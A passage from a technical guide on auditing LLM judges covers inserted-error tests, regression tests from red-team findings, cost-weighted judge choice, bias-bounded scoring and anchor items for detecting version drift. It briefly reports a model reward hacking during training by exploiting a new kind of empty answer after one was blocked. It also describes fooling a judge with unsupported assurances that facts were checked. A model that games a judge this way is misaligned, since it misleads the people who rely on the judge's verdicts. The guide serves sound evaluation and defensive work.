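A narrow confidence interval doesn't help if the tester measured the wrong feature. A developer could use thousands of texts to show that headings and spacing don't affect a judge, but miss its preference for confident wording. The tester also chooses the doses, and leaving out the small ones would hide a weakness like Judge B's. Developers who test their own judge have an incentive to choose an easier test, and may do so unintentionally.

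Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI peer review, a model inserted contradictions into scientific papers. Every review system tested did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted ones. This suggests that a curve from inserted errors will often overstate how well a judge finds real ones, though real mistakes may also differ in kind from the inserted ones.

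The shape of the response can also differ between sets of reports. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) compared the number of errors that judges found with the number marked by experts. Most judges reported too many errors when a report had fewer than six and too few when it had more than six. In a different set of reports, with inserted errors, the judges found most of the false findings but undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one. The source of the errors is only one possible reason for the difference, because the reports themselves also differed.

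Omissions are particularly hard to imitate. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges of medical notes that AI had drafted from recorded consultations. When an edit added or altered a fact, the judges scored the damaged note below the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge. When an edit removed a fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

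32% of the facts appeared more than once in a note. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed the checks. Most of the others failed because some trace remained or the note no longer read naturally. A graded test built only from complete removals would leave out many realistic omissions. The researchers also found that cutoffs chosen using their edited notes did not work on notes from commercial products.

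A mistake in building a test can make a judge appear to have a bias it doesn't have. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a set of false answers that a length limit had cut to a few words. This fault made one nonexistent bias appear in the results and distorted the measured preference for formatting, in one case reversing its direction. Ballı then planted a similar fault in a test built by making simple edits to correct answers, and comparing each edited text with its original caught every case. That comparison is impossible when a model writes the false answers from scratch.

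### Turning a finding into a regression test

Red-teaming finds features that a graded test can then measure. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) points out that red-teaming is often episodic, so later versions of a system may not face the same attacks, and recommends turning findings into tests that developers can rerun. For a judge, the steps are as follows:

1. Reproduce the failure. Suppose a red team finds that Judge D passes an unfaithful summary which assures readers that someone has checked the facts. Run the judge ten times with the assurance and ten times without it.
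2. Name the feature and state the expected relation. Here, unsupported assurances should not make the judge less likely to flag an error.
3. Build a ladder from new texts, sampled from the kind the judge will read. The original summary is a poor basis for a rate, because the team found it by looking for a failure. Add 0, 1, 2 and 4 assurances to each summary, and make matching versions with neutral sentences of the same length.
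4. Measure the curve, using both clean and faulty summaries.
5. Count how often the feature occurs in real answers. If the judge will provide rewards, also count how often the model produces the feature before training, and estimate its exposure.
6. Keep the texts and rerun them whenever the judge's model, prompt or rubric changes.

Suppose Judge D reads 200 summaries with two errors each and flags these shares:

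| Sentences added | Assurances | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 42% | 49% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 34% | 48% |

Two assurances lower the detection rate by 15 points, and further assurances lower it only slightly more. The neutral sentences hardly change the rate, so length is not the cause.

The clean summaries help to explain the drop. If two assurances also lower the false alarm rate from 5% to 2%, Judge D's sensitivity barely changes, from 1.64 to 1.67. The assurances would then have made it less ready to report faults, rather than less able to notice them. But with 200 clean summaries, false alarms fall only from ten to four, so the tester would need more clean summaries to be confident.

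For the regression test, the developer might require that two assurances lower the detection rate by no more than five percentage points. Suppose assurances have no real effect on a new version of the judge, but noise changes 10% of its verdicts, equally in both directions. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.10/200), or 2.2 points, so the judge would fail the test by chance about 1% of the time.

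Passing the regression test shows that the known fault has not returned, but the judge may have others. Lyu and colleagues repeated four training runs with a rule that blocked one kind of empty answer. In all four, the model exploited a different kind. A red team should therefore search again after each repair, and the developer should hide some test texts from the people who adjust the judge's prompt.

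## Using an audit to accept, limit or replace a judge

A dose-response curve shows how often a judge misses faults of a given size. The acceptable miss rate depends on how much harm each missed fault does and how often faults of that size occur in real use. SANE's faithfulness tests ranked 11 models in nearly the same order as human labels did, but a ranking can't show whether a model is good enough, because even the best one may miss too many faults.

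### Weighting each dose by cost and frequency

Suppose a developer must choose between Judge D, the imaginary pass-or-fail judge, and a new one, Judge F. Judge F is better at finding small errors but worse at finding large ones, and it raises more false alarms. The last two columns show how many of every 1,000 summaries contain each number of errors. The older summarising model often makes several errors in one summary, while the newer one mostly makes small errors.

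| Errors | Judge D correct | Judge F correct | Older model's summaries | Newer model's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 90% | 700 | 700 |
| 1 | 23% | 45% | 30 | 200 |
| 2 | 50% | 58% | 50 | 70 |
| 4 | 77% | 68% | 100 | 20 |
| 8 | 89.5% | 73.5% | 120 | 10 |

Averaged over the five doses, both judges are right 66.9% of the time. To compare them in use, the developer adds up the cost of their mistakes:

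expected cost = *n*₀ × *g* × *c*₀ + Σ *n*(*d*) × *m*(*d*) × *c*(*d*)

In the first term, *n*₀ is the number of clean summaries, *g* is the false alarm rate and *c*₀ is the cost of a false alarm. In the sum, *n*(*d*) is the number of summaries with *d* errors, *m*(*d*) is the share of them that the judge misses, and *c*(*d*) is the cost of missing one.

Suppose each published error counts as one unit of loss, so missing a summary with four errors counts as four, and a false alarm counts as half a unit because it takes up an editor's time. For the older model's summaries, the loss per 1,000 is 283 units with Judge D and 476 with Judge F. For the newer model's, it is 268 with Judge D and 251 with Judge F. Judge F is therefore the better choice once small errors are common, but only narrowly, and the two judges would be about equal if a false alarm counted as a full unit.

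People have to label a random sample of real summaries to estimate the error frequencies, because the judge's flags leave out the errors it misses.

False alarms matter most when faults are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for invented citations, calculates that if 2% of references were invented, only 4% of GPT-5.1's warnings would be right. The paper notes that the ranking of the tools stays the same at any base rate. This is true if they are ranked by the share of their warnings that are right, but the order can change if they are ranked by the total harm from false alarms and missed faults.

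For judges that compare two answers, Usami and colleagues give a formula with separate penalties for wrong choices, ties, unreadable verdicts and preferences between identical answers. Readers can use it to decide when the paper's strict prompt is worth using. Under that prompt, Qwen2.5 32B made fewer wrong choices but declared many more ties, so the strict prompt gives a lower total penalty as long as the penalty for a tie is less than about 27% of the penalty for a wrong choice. This threshold counts the one unreadable verdict under the strict prompt as a wrong choice. Qwen3.6 35B made more wrong choices and declared more ties under the strict prompt, so for that model the strict prompt never gives a lower total penalty.

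*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found a similar dependence in fact-checking. The paper added a step to stop judges from picking a side when the evidence conflicts. On one dataset, the step had a clear advantage only if picking a side counted as a worse error than other wrong verdicts.

### Setting tolerances and stating a range

The cheaper of two judges may still be unacceptable. To set a limit for each dose, the developer decides how much harm to allow there and divides it by the harm that would result if the judge missed everything:

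largest tolerable miss rate = allowed harm / (*n*(*d*) × *c*(*d*))

Suppose the developer allows 20 units of harm at each dose per 1,000 of the newer model's summaries.

| Errors | Largest tolerable miss rate | Judge D misses | Judge F misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 77% | 55% |
| 2 | 14% | 50% | 42% |
| 4 | 25% | 23% | 32% |
| 8 | 25% | 10.5% | 26.5% |

Judge F is cheaper overall but exceeds the 25% miss-rate limit at every dose. Judge D is clearly within the limit at eight errors but only narrowly within it at four, where it missed 46 of 200 summaries (23%). With a sample of that size, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that its true miss rate at four errors is above the limit.

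Whether to accept that risk depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If accepting a bad judge does λ times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the developer should accept only when the chance that the judge is bad is below 1/(1 + λ). A one-in-four chance is therefore too high if λ is more than three. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) uses the same ratio to approve manufacturing processes. Raising the ratio means approving fewer bad processes but rejecting more good ones, especially those near the threshold. Testing more summaries reduces both kinds of mistake.

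The developer can then state where the judge may be trusted. For Judge D, the fitted curve supports the claim that it catches at least three-quarters of news summaries with five or more factual errors. A pass from Judge D is weak evidence that a summary is correct, because 23% of the newer model's summaries that it passes contain an error, compared with 30% of all the newer model's summaries. The statement should also name the types of error and the lengths of text that the audit covered.

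### Inserting faults into clinical work

An audit may show that several imperfect checks work better together than any of them alone. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested this on MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system in which AI agents look up results and place orders. Two agents each completed 315 tasks twice, producing 1,260 runs. Ghafouri kept runs as clean originals only if they passed both the benchmark's grader, which uses reference answers and rules for orders, and a stricter rule-based checker, which examines each step. Ghafouri added scripted runs where suitable agent runs were lacking, which brought the total to 193 originals.

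Ghafouri then made 416 copies with one fault each, and updated the final answer where necessary to keep it consistent. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields. Six open models judged the runs under eight combinations of instructions and available information. The table compares the grader, the checker and a majority of the judges. The judges in this comparison saw the full run.

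| Inserted fault | Copies | Grader | Checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Order contradicts a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
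| Missing order reported as placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader had the highest overall detection rate, but it accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check, because the final order was still correct and the grader didn't examine how the agent had reached it. Combining the checker with the majority of judges raised detection to 97% without using the reference answers. For every type of fault except misreported values, either the checker or the judges caught all the copies. The missed 3% must therefore all be misreported values, and they make up about a fifth of the faults of that type.

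The judges needed to see the full run to tell faulty runs from correct ones. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and were no more likely to flag faulty ones. With the full run, including the record system's responses, they flagged only 6% of correct runs. Individual judges still differed widely. The larger gpt-oss model caught 96% of faults but flagged 14% of correct runs, while the smaller one caught 71% and flagged 1%. If 1% of runs contained a fault, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be right, rising to 63% if 5% of runs did.

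The study doesn't measure how many false alarms come with the 97%, because every clean original had to pass the checker. The checker also had rules for many of the faults that Ghafouri chose to insert, so it may do worse on others. Every dose error was tenfold, so the results don't show how small an error the judges can detect.

Ghafouri also applied the grader and checker to the unmodified agent runs. The checker flagged nine (1.5%) of the 587 runs that the grader passed. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision. This fault resembles the inserted one that the grader always missed.

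### Repairing or limiting a judge

If an irrelevant input affects the verdict, the safest repair is to remove it, since warning the judge did not always stop an earlier score from lowering the new one. In Ghafouri's study, judges detected misreported values better without access to the agent's reasoning, and performed about as well overall.

Changing the rubric helps when a judge identifies a fault but doesn't count it against the run. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts in which the judge had passed a run with a misreported value. In nine, the judge acknowledged in its explanation that the value contradicted the record. A rubric that fails any run with such a contradiction might fix those cases, but the developer would have to repeat the audit, because the first one tested the judge with the old rubric.

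Rule-based checks suit faults that can be defined exactly in code, such as a missing laboratory request. Adding judges usually helps less, because they tend to miss the same faults. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled one small judge repeatedly and took the majority verdict. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five.

The developer can also send some cases to people, such as those with scores near a pass mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Adjusting its scores with 100 human-marked essays cut that to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%. It was still wrong about 26% of essays, too many for it to decide alone.

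Checking against a trusted source also costs money. *JuryProbe* (2026) presents a method for deciding when a panel of fact-checking judges needs reference documents. Sending claims for these checks beat working without references if the cost of a reference was below a limit, which ranged from 16% to 42% of the harm from accepting a false claim.

### Bias-bounded evaluation

If the bias remains, the developer can report less precise scores. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a method with a formal guarantee:

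1. Score a fixed batch of answers.
2. Make a random irrelevant change to one answer, such as new formatting, and measure how far the list of scores moves. Repeat this many times and calculate the root-mean-square shift, Δ.
3. Choose a tolerance τ and a failure probability δ. The method requires τ > Δ√(2/δ).
4. If Δ is too large, shrink all the scores towards a central value, which reduces Δ by the same factor.
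5. Add random noise to each score, up to a maximum that the method calculates.

Another random change of the same kind will then move the final scores by more than τ with a probability of at most δ. The researchers applied the method to four judges on Arena-Hard, with δ = 0.01 and a tolerance that the paper gives as 0.5 in some places and 0.05 in others. The adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

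Although the method uses noise, the guarantee holds without it, because the formula sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum. With 500 answers, τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the noise can have a standard deviation of at most 0.014 points per answer.

At these settings, the guarantee requires Δ to be below 0.035. If the measured shift were 0.2, the scores would have to shrink to less than 18% of their original spread, which would reduce the gap between a 1 and a 5 to 0.7 points. Shrinking also reduces the effect of real faults on the score by the same factor, so the judge gets no better at distinguishing a factual error from a change of layout. Judge C, which gives every summary a 4, would meet the guarantee without any adjustment.

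The method also assumes that the judge gives the same score every time and that the tester knows the true Δ, but in practice the tester estimates it from a sample. The guarantee covers only the tested batch and kinds of change, plus unknown biases whose effects are no larger than the measured ones. Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the scores are accurate. A simpler option is to publish the measured uncertainty. If 95% of harmless edits move a score by 0.4 points or less, the developer can report a score of 3.8 as "3.4 to 4.2".

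### Why an audit expires

An audit covers one judge and one mix of texts, and either can change. When the developer in the first example replaced the older summarising model, Judge F became the better choice although neither judge had changed. JuryProbe tested a similar shift. An initial audit found no need for reference documents in any of ten trials. The researchers then replaced false claims with ones that contained wrong numbers. Once these made up a quarter of the false claims, a new audit found that references were needed in all ten trials. Without a new audit, the panel would eventually have accepted 43% of false claims.

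A newer judge isn't necessarily better. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax on four sets of human-labelled answers. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a significant gain in accuracy, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. No judge was the most accurate on every set.

Replacing a judge can also make scoring harsher or more lenient. In all five version changes that *LLM Judges as Raters* tested, average essay scores moved by more than chance would explain. On a 1,000-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that changed judges between two terms could mistake such a shift for a change in its students' writing.

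### Anchor items

A tester can detect these changes by scoring a fixed set of texts, called anchors, with both the old judge and the new one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* distinguishes three results, which the table illustrates with invented scores for news summaries.

| Anchor | Old judge | Constant shift | Changed ranking | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
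| One wrong date | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| One missing fact | 3.8 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Four wrong dates | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 4.0 |

If the new judge scores every text 0.4 lower than the old judge did, the developer can add 0.4 to the new scores and continue. If the ranking has changed, adding a constant will not restore it, so the developer has to rescore the old texts with the new judge or keep the old judge. The developer should not use a judge that has lost resolution.

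The paper compared old and new versions of three models as judges of research proposals, using 48 anchors and a larger pool of other proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score but still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a developer who read only its explanations could have missed the problem.

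The proposed test checks first for lost resolution, then for a changed ranking, and finally for a constant shift. A ranking counts as changed if the old and new judges agree with each other less than two runs of either judge do. All three replacement judges met that condition on the larger pool, so even Qwen's scores would need more than a constant correction, although the paper treats it mainly as a case of constant shift.

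The researchers set the thresholds after seeing some of the data, so the better evidence comes from two later judge replacements. In the first, GPT-5.5 was stricter on the anchors than GPT-5.4 but could still separate good proposals from bad. A larger test confirmed this, and calibration cut disagreements at the pass mark from 33% to 19%. The researchers tested the second replacement, between two DeepSeek models, only on the anchors.

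Anchors can also show whether a falling average score means that the product got worse or that the judge changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had the current judge regularly rescore human-labelled anchors. Changes in the product can't affect those scores, so a shift in them suggests that the judge changed. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of simulations where nothing had changed. Li instead used a test that stays valid no matter how often someone checks the results.

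With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 new items, the method detected a real version change in 7% of simulations. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new items, it detected the change in all simulations on one dataset and in 83% on another. If the product and the judge change together, the method attributes the change to the judge, so the developer should check the product again after correcting the scores.

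### A schedule for re-auditing

The intervals below are starting points. A judge that affects many decisions a day needs more frequent checks.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before any change to the model, prompt, rubric, settings or software that reads the verdicts | Score all anchors with both judges, then run the dose ladders on the new one |
| Every week, if another company hosts the model | Rescore at least 20 anchors and compare each score with its earlier value |
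| Every three months | Have people label a random sample of real texts, then update the frequencies and costs |
| When the judged model changes or starts training against the judge | Sample its new outputs, search for new faults and add ladders for them |
| Every year, or when the human standard changes | Relabel the anchors and replace some, keeping the rest for comparison |

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes with a probability of at least 86%. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. The number of anchors needed therefore depends on the smallest change that would affect a decision.

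### What an audit report should contain

Missing records can make a result impossible to interpret. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points after the first round. But the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and nobody had recorded how often that happened. Some of the gain may have come from judges producing readable verdicts in later rounds. An audit report should include at least the following:

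- The exact model version, prompt, rubric and settings, and how the software handles unreadable verdicts.
- The scoring criterion, the intended use and the kinds of text tested.
- The expected relations, doses, tolerances and exclusions, with the date on which the tester fixed them.
- The edited texts, the number discarded and the results of the human checks.
- The number of texts and verdicts at every dose, including zero, for each type of fault.
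- Stability, responsiveness and the fitted curves, with intervals that treat the text as the unit.
- The costs and frequencies behind the decision, and how far each could change before the decision would.
- The range in which the judge may be trusted, and who or what handles cases outside it.
- The anchor scores and the events that require a new audit.
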